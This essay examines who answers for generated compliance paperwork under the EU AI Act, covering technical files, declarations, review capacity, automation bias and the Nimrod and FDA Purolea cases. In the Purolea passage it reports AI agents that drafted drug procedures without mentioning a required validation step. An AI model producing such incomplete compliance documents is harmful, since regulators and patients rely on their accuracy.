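# Automated compliance paperwork and the responsibility of the person who signs it

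## What is signed, who signs it and what the law asks of them

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a company shows that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. The European Union has long used it for goods such as toys, machinery and medical devices, and in 2024 the EU's AI Act extended it to artificial intelligence systems it classes as high-risk. An outside organisation must assess some products, but the makers of many others do the assessment themselves. In both cases, the company compiles the evidence in a technical file and issues a short declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for the product's compliance. A named person, the signatory, signs the declaration on the company's behalf.

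Software now writes much of this paperwork by filling in templates, copying results from system records or drafting prose with a language model. The result is a generated document. Bauer Group's *EU Declaration of Conformity* describes a scheme that produces the declaration itself from a single data file. A person still signs the document, and most readers take the signature to mean that somebody has checked it. A signatory who lacks the necessary knowledge and has not checked the document gives a nominal signature, a habit commonly called rubber-stamping. A nominal signature looks like any other, so researchers sometimes test reviewers by planting a known mistake, called a seeded error, in a document and seeing whether they find it.

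The same doubt applies to other kinds of assurance, which is the work of testing, auditing or certifying a system to give people grounds to trust a claim about it. A familiar example is the SOC 2 report, an accountant's report on a service company's security controls that many business customers in the United States demand. The AI Act regulates its paperwork in more detail than most such schemes, so we can determine fairly exactly from its text what a signature legally entails.

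### From the technical file to the declaration

Suppose a company sells a hiring tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The Act calls the company the provider, because it develops the system (or has someone develop it) and puts it on the market under its own name. The employer that uses the tool is the deployer. Employment is one of the eight areas in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the list expressly covers tools that filter applications and evaluate candidates. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) cautions that not every AI system in those eight areas counts as high-risk.

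The provider first has to build the tool to meet the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which cover risk management, training and test data, logging, information for the deployer, human oversight, accuracy and security. The provider also needs a quality management system, which consists of written policies and procedures and includes an "accountability framework" dividing responsibilities among managers and staff. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's working copy of the Act, gives the current wording of these rules and marks the changes of July 2026.

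Then comes the file. Under Article 11 the provider must draw it up before the tool goes on sale, keep it up to date, and write it so that it demonstrates compliance to the authorities. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. For the hiring tool the provider would have to describe:

- the tool's intended purpose, its versions, and the hardware and software it works with;
- the design choices and the reasons for them, including assumptions about the people on whom employers will use it;
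- where the training data came from, and how staff selected, labelled and cleaned it;
- the tests, the metrics and any potentially discriminatory impact, together with the test logs and with test reports that the responsible persons have dated and signed;
- how accurate the tool is for particular groups of applicants, and what could foreseeably go wrong;
- the risk management system, later changes to the tool, the technical standards applied, and the plan for monitoring after sale.

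A copy of the declaration also goes into the file. Smaller firms may use a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept.

Some of these items are facts already recorded in another system, such as a version number or a test log. A program can copy them, probably more reliably than a tired engineer. Other items record a judgement, such as why a metric is appropriate or whether the residual risk is tolerable. Article 9 requires only that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", and does not specify who makes that judgement.

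Once the file is complete, the provider assesses the tool against it. The European Commission's *Article 43* page explains that for points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include employment, providers follow internal control and no notified body is involved. A notified body is an organisation that an EU state has appointed to assess products before sale. Annex VI sets out internal control in a few lines. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines the technical file to assess whether the tool complies, and verifies that the tool's actual development and its monitoring after sale are consistent with the file. A generated file that describes a development process nobody followed should fail this last check if someone does it carefully.

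Biometric systems, such as software that identifies people at a distance by their faces, can face a stricter route. Their providers may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised European standards or any common specifications the Commission has issued. Otherwise a notified body must assess both the quality management system and the file. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out its powers. The body may inspect the training and test data, demand further evidence, and run its own tests if it finds the provider's unsatisfactory. As a last resort it may obtain access to the trained model. It can refuse a certificate, with reasons, and it carries out periodic audits. Products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, go through their sector's procedure with the AI requirements added. The Commission can also later require notified-body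 assessment for hiring tools and the other Annex III uses, taking into account how well internal control works and how much capacity the notified bodies have.

The provider of the hiring tool then draws up and signs the declaration, attaches the CE mark, and registers the tool in an EU database, submitting a copy of the declaration with the registration. The provider keeps the file and the declaration for ten years. If the tool is substantially modified, it needs a new assessment.

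Companies further down the chain add little scrutiny. An importer must verify that the provider has carried out the assessment and drawn up the file, and a distributor must verify that the product has the CE mark and comes with a copy of the declaration. Both must hold a product back if they have reason to think it does not comply, but nobody after the provider has a routine duty to check whether the file is accurate. For a self-assessed product, the file's accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on what the provider does before signing.

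### What the signature asserts, and who answers for it

Annex V sets out what the declaration must contain. The declaration identifies the system and the provider, and states that the system complies with the AI Act and with any other EU law that requires such a declaration. Because the hiring tool processes applicants' personal data, the declaration must also state that the tool complies with EU data protection law. If the provider relied on technical standards, the declaration lists them. It ends with the place and date, the signatory's name and function, the person or company they sign for, and the signature.

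Annex V does not require the signatory to declare that they have read the file, made inquiries, or believe the contents to be accurate. Nor does it set any requirements for the signatory's rank, training or independence. On a literal reading, the signatory is asserting a fact about a product on behalf of a company. In ordinary speech, people are expected to have grounds for the facts they assert, but the Act does not state that expectation.

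The provider assumes responsibility for compliance by drawing up the declaration, under the fourth paragraph of Article 47, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 47* page. Annex V requires the declaration to state that it is issued under the provider's "sole responsibility", and the fill-in form in Bauer Group's *Template* uses the same phrase. Article 16 separately requires providers to sell only compliant systems, so a company cannot escape that duty by leaving the declaration unsigned.

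The Act's fines fall on "operators" (providers, deployers, importers and the like) and on notified bodies. An employee who signs for a company is neither, so the Act's text does not support the warning, common in commercial guides, that the signatory is personally liable. The exception is a person who is also the provider, such as a sole trader who sells software under their own name. A signatory may still be liable under national law, because Article 99 leaves the detailed rules on penalties to the member states and general law continues to apply to individuals. Someone who knowingly signs a false declaration could face a fraud charge in many countries. In Germany, the law on regulatory offences allows fines on people who manage a company or who neglect to supervise it, though it is not yet clear how far authorities will use it for breaches of the AI Act. Personal liability would depend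 on a national rule and on what the person did or failed to do, and signing alone would seldom be enough.

Article 99 has three tiers of fines. Each combines a fixed sum with a share of worldwide annual turnover. For a large company the higher of the two is the ceiling, and for small and medium-sized firms it is the lower, which makes a great difference in practice:

| Infringement | Ceiling | Large company, turnover €2 billion | Small firm, turnover €10 million |
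|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited AI practices | €35 million or 7% | €140 million | €700,000 |
| Breach of a provider's duties, including assessment and declaration | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €300,000 |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €100,000 |

The lowest tier penalises false information only when a company supplies it to a notified body or a national authority "in reply to a request". It therefore doesn't cover an untrue sentence in a file in the provider's archive until an authority asks for the file. The first submission to a notified body is an application and arguably not a reply, so the tier may cover only the later answers to the body's questions.

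A provider with a bad file could still face a middle-tier fine. Article 16 obliges providers to meet all the Section 2 requirements, including Article 11 on the technical file. A file that misdescribes the tool arguably fails to "demonstrate" compliance, which would put the provider in breach even if the tool worked well. When authorities set a fine, they also consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent, and which technical and organisational measures the company had in place. A provider that can show how its staff reviewed a generated file should therefore face a lower fine than one that cannot.

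### Human oversight does not mean reading the file

Article 14 of the Act, "Human oversight", applies to the system while it is in use, not to its paperwork. The provider must design the hiring tool so that the recruiter using it can understand its limits, interpret a ranking, and disregard or reverse it. The recruiter must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. The Act has no matching rule for the compliance officer who reads a technical file drafted by a language model, although that file is also machine output.

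If the drafting software is itself an AI system, the provider is also its deployer, and the Act's general duty on AI literacy covers the staff who operate it. That duty is now weak. Lewis Silkin notes that since July 2026 companies have had to take measures that support literacy, but they don't have to achieve a specific outcome.

Annex VI of the Act comes closest to obliging a human being to check the file. It says that "the provider examines the information contained in the technical documentation". But the provider is normally a company, and Annex VI does not mention a natural person, any qualification or a record of the examination. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.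 Because the drafters wrote such a rule there, a court might conclude that they left it out of Annex VI on purpose.

The Act can also be read the opposite way, as meaning that somebody at the provider should read the file, and this seems the better reading. The purpose of the examination is to assess whether the system complies, and a company can exercise that sort of judgement only through its people. A provider whose software both wrote and approved the file would have trouble explaining who had examined anything. The accountability framework in the quality management system also supports this reading, since it has to set out what managers and other staff are responsible for, and examination procedures are among the matters it covers. However, the person who reads the file need not be the signatory, and the Act does not require the two to speak to each other.

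Annex IV requires the "responsible persons" to date and sign the test reports. These people will often have run or supervised the tests, so they are likely to know more about what they are signing than the person who signs the declaration, who may be several steps away from the work.

### Where EU law does define human review

Article 50 of the same Act describes review much more fully, but for a different kind of text. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses AI to generate text that informs the public on matters of public interest has had to disclose that AI generated it. This duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

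In guidelines from July 2026, the European Commission (2026) defined human review as one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examining the substance of the text and, at a minimum, checking the facts. Spell-checking, automated review and "cursory editorial approval" do not qualify. If an AI system makes substantive changes after the sign-off, the exemption lapses. The person or body with editorial responsibility has ultimate legal responsibility for publication, and the public should be able to find out who that is. The guidelines are meant to help authorities and companies in practice, and the European Commission (2026) deferred their formal adoption until all the translations were ready.

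A technical file would need this kind of review, but the rule does not cover it. Article 50 applies to published text, and the European Commission excludes texts that stay inside an organisation. It also excludes a consultant's AI-assisted advice to a client on complying with legislation. Reports for investors on a listed company's website are covered, but a sustainability report can be published without a label if professionals in the compliance department have properly reviewed it. Oddly, a company must therefore have a competent person check the facts in an AI-written sustainability report before publishing it unlabelled, but no such express condition applies when it declares that its hiring tool is lawful.

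The contrast should not be overstated, because review under Article 50 is optional. Publishers can use it to avoid a disclosure duty, but if they skip it, they only have to add a label. Even under Article 50, the reviewer need not be the one who holds editorial responsibility, and a company can hold it. Still, the guidelines show that EU officials can explain in a few sentences how a real review differs from a nominal one. A provider is free to adopt the same test for its technical files.

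### The timetable, and what companies sign today

No provider has yet had to sign a declaration for a high-risk system under the AI Act. The duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products that have their own safety laws now begin on 2 August 2028. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, the stated reason was that the harmonised standards and the notified bodies were not ready. Lewis Silkin point out that the substance of the duties on files, assessment and governance has not changed.

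The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 47, on the declaration, is in Section 5 and formally applied from August 2026. It has no practical effect yet, because the postponed sections contain the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements a provider would declare it had met, and the provider's duty to draw up the declaration.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an Annex III system already on the market before December 2027 is covered by the rules only if its provider substantially modifies it after that date. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are not modified. A hiring tool that a private employer buys in 2026 could therefore stay in use for years without a declaration, provided its maker does not substantially modify it.

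So far, companies have therefore been preparing, running pilots and documenting general-purpose models, the large models on which other products build. Providers have had to document these models since August 2025, but they have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market before then. They do not sign a declaration of conformity. The Commission can request their documentation and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A lawyer may send the reply, but the company remains fully responsible for its contents.

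The closest equivalents in the United States are state laws that require developers of the most capable models to publish information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a transparency report when they release a new model. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about the developer's compliance with its own framework, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar publication duties from January 2027, and the state's attorney general will be able to sue over missing reports and false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws put the duty on the company. What somebody at the company knew may still matter under the Californian law, because it excuses a false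 statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that published a generated report nobody had read would find it hard to argue that this was reasonable.

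## The case that the signature is a formality

The AI Act does not require signatories to have read the file, so the worth of a signature depends on what people at the company do before somebody signs. Sceptics think they do too little, for two different reasons. Some argue that automation is removing the knowledge that signatures used to be based on. Others argue that compliance signatures were largely ceremonial long before software could write the documents. People often make both arguments together, but a regulator who believed the first would act differently from one who believed the second.

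### What people learned by writing the file

When an engineer at the hiring tool's provider writes the section on accuracy for particular groups of applicants, they must first find the figures. If nobody tested the tool on applicants over sixty, the engineer will notice and either ask for a test or record the gap. Drafting the section is therefore a way to check the testing. A language model can write a smooth paragraph from whatever results it has, without anyone noticing which results are missing.

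The best testimony for this view comes from older industries that rely on safety cases. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a hazardous system such as a railway or a reactor is acceptably safe. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled testimony to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A senior railway inspector called the use of outside consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective". Senior executives said they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were. A report that Cullen commissioned suggested that employees who helped produce a safety case would be more committed to its arguments.

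These were experienced people, but they were giving opinions, and none of this evidence measures how much a drafter learns. Another weakness in the argument is that the signatory and the drafter are usually different people, so most signatories never learned much by drafting. Instead, they could ask the employee who had chosen each sentence, and who could defend it or admit that it was a guess. When software drafts the file, there may be no such person to ask.

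People who direct software can learn about its output in ways other than reviewing it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use software agents, programs that plan and carry out coding tasks largely on their own. The developers reviewed the results, but they also set rules before an agent started, planned the work with it and watched it run. A compliance officer who worked with a drafting tool this way, settling the outline and choosing the evidence for each section, would know a good deal about the finished file.

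But the same developers found agent-written code hard to review, and one of their shortcuts was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues concluded that the developers opted for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of the 17 worked at one large technology company, so the findings may not hold elsewhere. But these were expert users in well-resourced firms, and compliance staff with less technical knowledge would probably find review harder.

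### More files than hours

Even a conscientious reader has only so many hours. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expressed the problem as an inequality. Let V be the number of documents that need review in a given period, L the hours it takes to review one properly, and C the hours that reviewers have. Review can be substantive only if

V × L ≤ C

When V × L is larger than C, the reviewers must leave some documents unread or read all of them less carefully. The share they can cover properly is C ÷ (V × L), which Naito calls the coverage ratio.

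Suppose a provider issues 12 technical files a month, each file takes 10 hours to read properly, and the compliance team has 40 hours a month for reading. Reading them all would take 120 hours, so the team can read at most a third of the material. Whether it reads four files in full or spends three hours and twenty minutes on each, the provider signs a declaration for all 12.

The company may not notice that anything is wrong. Suppose also that each file contains two serious errors, and that a careful reader finds three errors in every four. The team reads four of the month's 12 files and corrects six of the eight errors in them. The month's other 18 errors go out under a signature. Managers see six corrections a month and may well conclude that review is working. If software then doubles the output to 24 files, the team still corrects six errors a month, while 42 go out. Naito argues more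 generally that institutions respond to the errors they detect, and that the undetected ones grow with volume.

An obvious reply is that most files are new versions of old ones, so the team needs to read only what has changed. If a comparison takes two hours instead of ten, the picture improves a great deal:

| Invented case | Hours needed per month | Hours available | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
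| 12 files, read in full | 120 | 40 | one third |
| 12 updated files, changes only | 24 | 40 | all |
| 10 updates, plus 2 new products read in full | 40 | 40 | all, with nothing to spare |
| 9 updates, plus 3 new products read in full | 48 | 40 | five sixths |
| 24 updated files, changes only | 48 | 40 | five sixths |

Reading only the changes has drawbacks. Someone must first have read each file in full, which would take the team three months for twelve files. The method works with a template, which leaves unchanged passages alone, but not with a language model that rephrases the whole file each time, because every line then looks new. The more serious weakness is that a comparison shows only changes in the text, and the danger is often that the product has changed and the text has not. If the developers retrain the ranking model but leave the old accuracy figures in the file, the comparison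 will not flag them.

The relief may also be temporary. If the hours needed grow at an annual rate g and the hours available stay fixed, the time until the team is overloaded is

t = ln(s) ÷ ln(1 + g)

where s is the hours available divided by the hours needed at the start. In the second row of the table s is 40 ÷ 24, or about 1.67. If the number of files grows by 30% a year, the team is overloaded again in just under two years. Doubling the team's hours would buy another 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate to 15% would stretch the original two years to about 3.7. Naito proves the general result that load growing at a compound rate must eventually overtake capacity that grows by a fixed amount each year, and draws the practical lesson that hiring, training and one-off savings only buy time. Only a lower growth rate changes the trend.

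Some evidence supports the basic mechanism. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were on average less likely to be valid. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. But Naito calls the inequality itself an uncalibrated hypothesis, and no institution has yet measured the point at which its own reviewers stop reading properly.

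Naito's argument applies only partly to a company's own files. Naito limits it to fields where anyone may submit, such as patents, litigation and academic peer review, and where no mechanical check can establish that a document is correct. A hospital that uses AI to help its own doctors falls outside those limits because it controls its caseload. A provider is more like the hospital, since it decides how many products to sell and how often to update them, and can hold back a release until somebody has read the file. The inequality still applies to the provider, but overload is not inevitable. If a company signs twelve files a month with time to read four, its managers have chosen to do so. Notified bodies are closer to a patent office, since they do not control how many providers apply or how much paperwork each one sends.

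### Whether a sample would do

The best objection to the capacity argument is that nobody needs to read everything. Financial auditors have long tested samples of transactions and given an opinion on the whole, and a compliance team could do the same with its files.

Suppose the team in the invented example picks four of the twelve files at random each month and recognises any faulty file it reads. If three of the twelve are faulty, the team has about a 75% chance of catching at least one, which should prompt it to check the rest. If only one is faulty, the chance falls to one in three. Over six months with one faulty file each month, the team would have a 91% chance of catching at least one, but on average it would miss four of the six. Sampling therefore finds rare faults more slowly than common ones.

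Automation may make mistakes easier to find, because a mistake in a template appears in all twelve files, including the first one anyone reads. Twelve engineers writing separately would each make different mistakes. A language model might repeat one misunderstanding in every file or make a different mistake in each.

Each declaration concerns a single product. A sample of four files with no errors gives a signatory some grounds for believing that the company's files are usually accurate, but much weaker grounds for declaring that a tool whose file nobody opened complies with the law. The team could instead spend its three hours and twenty minutes on every file, checking the statements that would do most harm if they were false. Someone would then have checked part of the file behind every signature, though two thirds of each file would go unread. The capacity argument therefore refutes the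 claim that someone has read the whole file, but not the claim that someone has checked the important parts.

### Fluent text and the nearest person

Sampling works only if a reader who meets a false statement notices it. People tend to judge text true when it is easy to process, as Naito points out, and language models write fluently whether or not the content is accurate. By one count that Naito cites, about one in twenty papers accepted at two computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that a model had probably invented. Expert reviewers had approved all of these papers. A program could have caught the errors by looking up each reference, so reviewers may have missed them more because they didn't check than because they couldn't detect them. Experiments with deliberately planted errors test reviewers' ability to detect errors more directly.

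Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, came to a pessimistic conclusion about human checks in general. Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of algorithms in public services. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, some protect the official's discretion to overrule the algorithm, and some require oversight to be "meaningful". Green compared these aims with research on how people use algorithms. Police officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In other studies, explanations of an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong, and training reduced automation bias without removing it. Green also cites an evaluation, however, in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

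Most of this research concerns predictions that an official cannot check at the time, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A reader of a technical file can often check a reported figure against the test log. Green's doubts about human ability therefore apply best to the parts of the file that record judgements.

Green's other criticism applies more closely to compliance paperwork. If officials and the public believe that a human check makes a doubtful system safe, they will accept systems they would otherwise reject. The Austrian employment service, for example, praised the precision of an algorithm that informed decisions about support for jobseekers, but answered critics by calling it only a second opinion that staff had to review. A company could defend a drafting tool in the same way, advertising its accuracy to the board and pointing to the signatory when anyone questions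 it. Green argues that policies requiring a human check would weaken the accountability of leaders and vendors even if the check worked well.

When something goes wrong, the reviewer is a convenient person to blame. Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds those who chose to use the system more responsible.

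*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish's first example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and the reactor lost cooling water. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a critical tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, and they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but the plant's managers had let a recurring blockage go unrepaired, and the designers had given the operators misleading instruments.

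A signatory who sees only a generated summary is in a similar position, since the summary is their only source of information. The comparison is imperfect because fines under the AI Act fall on the company, so a signatory who becomes a crumple zone is more likely to face discipline or dismissal than a fine. The signatory's rank also matters. Elish's description fits a junior compliance officer who signs because a manager expects it. A director who bought the drafting software, cut the review team and then signed had real control over the outcome, so it would be fair to blame them.

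### The Nimrod safety case

People signed files without reading them even when humans wrote every word, and none of this explains why. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and his report, *The Nimrod Review*, came out in 2009.

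The fire probably began when fuel overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, ran back along the fuselage and reached a hot-air duct. This hazard came from the aircraft's design and later modifications, and it had existed for years. From September 2002 the rules for military aircraft required a safety case that would identify such hazards. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The whole exercise took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to Haddon-Cave's figures, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

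The result was wrong about the very part of the aircraft that caught fire. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, describes the errors in its manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*:

| According to the safety case | On the actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area. | The area had neither. |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines were starting. | The duct was routinely in use throughout the flight. |
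| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler. | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition. |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours. | The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and one a fortnight by 2006. |

Aircrew or mechanics could have corrected several of these statements in minutes. Haddon-Cave found that nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped write the safety case and that very few people there knew it existed.

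In the summary of his report, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards in the safety case "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and had deliberately not disclosed how many at the handover meetings in 2004. The ministry's team did not read the company's reports carefully, signed the work off, and later classed the fatal hazard as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off without having read any of the reports. Almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems admitted and apologised for failings in how it had applied its internal procedures.

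Haddon-Cave documented uninformed signatures for one aircraft, the Nimrod, and judged that a competent safety case would have prevented its loss. He could not show how common such signatures were, because he studied the Nimrod only after it had crashed. But he listed a dozen weaknesses of military safety cases in general, including excessive length, routine use of consultants, and audits of process instead of substance. Witnesses at the Ladbroke Grove inquiry had made several of the same criticisms of railway safety cases. Sujan and colleagues (2016) report that safety cases are an accepted practice in several industries, but that some studies found little evidence that they work as a regulatory tool.

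Haddon-Cave criticised ten people, including managers at all three organisations and two successive heads of defence logistics, who had presided over years of cuts and reorganisation. This spread the blame more widely than Elish's account would suggest. A slow inquiry has access to documents and witnesses that reporters lack two weeks after an accident, so it can trace responsibility beyond the nearest person.

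### Checking the records of checking

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, offers an explanation of why such exercises spread. His book *The Audit Society* described an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s. Audits had once dealt mainly with company accounts, but now they also covered hospitals, teaching, environmental performance and value for money. Power traced the growth to political demands for accountability, and the LSE credits him with identifying the trend first.

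Power argues that auditors cannot inspect everything an organisation does, so they inspect its systems of control. The organisation learns what they look for and produces records they can check. Over time, everyone's attention moves from the work to the evidence that somebody has supervised it. The book's subtitle is *Rituals of Verification*, and a ritual in this sense can reassure the public without uncovering much. A signature at the end of a technical file is such a ritual if an inspector checks only whether somebody signed.

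Power's book interprets a broad social change. It helps us understand ritual checking, but he did not count how many audits missed serious faults, so we cannot use it to estimate what proportion of signatures are nominal. Maltby (2007), in *There is no such thing as audit society*, rejected the whole diagnosis. Other critics asked what mechanism makes the effects persist and change. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, answers them with a model centred on the audit trail, the chain of records that lets an outsider trace a claim back to its source. He had set out that model in detail in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019). If he is right that the trail itself shapes what organisations do, then software that produces a complete trail at almost no cost should strengthen ritual checking, although it did not create it.

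The Nimrod safety case is the strongest evidence against treating all such paperwork as ritual. It was full of errors, but it did list the fatal hazard as open and unclassified, which showed at least that nobody had assessed it. Anyone who had read the reports and asked about the open items would have had good reason to refuse to sign, but the people who signed did not look. Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and recommended that the ministry keep them, make them shorter, write them in-house and rename them "risk cases".

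### What slower automation would restore

The two complaints disagree about whether signers knew what was in the files before automation. If they did, a regulator could protect that knowledge by slowing automation. It might require employees to draft the risk sections themselves, or limit how many generated files a company may issue for each reviewer. If signers never had that knowledge, the same rules would mostly bring back files that people wrote by hand and nobody read.

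The Nimrod case counts against the simplest version of the capacity argument. The ministry's team and QinetiQ had a single safety case to review, and it took nearly four years to produce. They were under pressure from cuts and reorganisation, but it is hard to believe that QinetiQ had no time to read any of the reports. People need a reason to read as well as time, and those who think a product is safe anyway don't have one. More hours for review would not have changed that assumption.

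But the same case supports the argument about drafting. The ministry's team, in Haddon-Cave's words, "outsourced its thinking". It got its document from people who did not fly or maintain the aircraft, and few of its own staff could say where a statement came from. A company that accepts a generated file without questions is in much the same position. A company loses knowledge when the people who know the product stop contributing to the file, whether a consultant or a program writes it.

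The effect of slowing automation would depend on how a company worked before. If its engineers wrote the file and the signatory could question them, a drafting tool may remove something valuable, and there is a case for having the engineers keep writing some of the file. But a company that bought its files from consultants would go back to them if software were restricted. That might even do harm, because a program that copied the equipment list from an accurate, current record would not have listed a fire suppression system that the Nimrod did not have.

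## The case that responsibility holds and automation improves assurance

Defenders of generated paperwork argue that a company remains responsible for a document no matter who drafted it, and that software can keep a file up to date as the product changes, at a price small firms can afford. Some add that cheap compliance would let legislators demand more safety. The claim about responsibility can be true even if the others are false, since a company can be fully liable for a file that nobody has read.

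### The Purolea letter

In late October 2025, investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent three days at Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The company told them it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. It had used the agents to create its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which set out how staff should make and check each product.

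The warning letter that followed on 2 April, FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), cited the company for failing to review what the AI agents had written, in breach of 21 CFR 211.22(c). That regulation makes a drug company's quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications that affect a product's quality. It does not mention AI, but FDA could apply it to this case without a new rule. The letter did not object to the use of AI as such.

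The investigators also found that Purolea had sold drugs without process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. Another regulation, 21 CFR 211.100, requires this validation. The company replied that it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it. The agency cited the violation anyway, as an example of overreliance on AI.

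By the time of the letter, Purolea had stopped making drugs and had promised to stop distributing them. If it restarts and uses AI, "an authorized human representative" of its quality unit must review and clear whatever the agents produce. The agency also told the company to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation before any restart, and asked how it would verify the drugs still on sale and within their expiry dates.

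Purolea had more serious failings than its paperwork. Investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in several areas, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area to the outdoors. The company released products without testing them for harmful microbes, and sold unapproved remedies for shingles and genital herpes. The agency would probably have sent a warning letter even if Purolea had never used AI, so the case is weak evidence of how competent companies use these tools.

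It does show how the law treats the excuse. In the same letter, the FDA says it regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer, which stays responsible for its drugs regardless of its contracts. The case for shifting any of that responsibility to software is weaker than for a contractor, because nobody can fine or sue software. The warning letter was the agency's fourth to cite the use of AI as a violation, according to Adrien (2026), *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI*.

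Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, quoted a lawyer, Kalie Richardson, who thought the agency objected to the lack of review, not to drafting with AI. Richardson added that nobody at the company seemed to know enough to recognise that the AI was wrong. A reviewer who did not know the rules could have read every generated page without noticing that process validation was missing. A duty to review therefore achieves little unless the reviewer knows, without the software's help, what the document should contain.

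The American drug rule is also stricter than the AI Act, because it names the unit that must approve the documents, while Annex VI mentions only "the provider". A company that skips the review has broken the rule even if the documents are correct and nobody was harmed.

### Files that change with the product

The AI Act requires providers to keep their technical files up to date, which is hard to do by hand when the product changes often. Suppose the maker of the hiring tool releases a new version every two weeks, and a compliance officer revises the file every six months. If every release changes something the file should mention, the file is up to date for only two weeks in every 26, about 8% of the time. A program that rebuilt the file at each release with the latest test results would keep those results current all year.

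*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that manual methods cannot keep up with the scale of AI systems and how fast they change, and predicts that automated compliance will become the only feasible kind. Manual reporting also sets a low standard. According to the Institute for Law & AI's article *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, regulated companies commonly submit inaccurate or outdated data, and many agencies lack the resources to pursue them.

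Młodawski and Wolniak, in *Lightweight AI Governance (LAIG) Framework for SMEs*, designed a system of this sort after interviewing five Polish start-ups. The technical file is stored with the product's source code as seven text files that follow the order of Annex IV. A developer fills in a short form about the system's purpose, users and data. A language model drafts the text from the answers and inserts the word VERIFY wherever its confidence is low. An expert resolves each mark, corrects the figures and approves the draft, and the version history records the changes. Finally, a program builds a fresh technical file and blocks the product's release if any VERIFY mark remains or if an Annex IV item is blank without a stated reason.

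Such a gate would have stopped the Nimrod safety case because the case still had open hazards. The gate would not have caught the false entries, because it checks only whether an entry exists. The marks appear only where the model's confidence is low, so its high-confidence mistakes go unmarked, and a hurried expert can delete a mark without checking anything.

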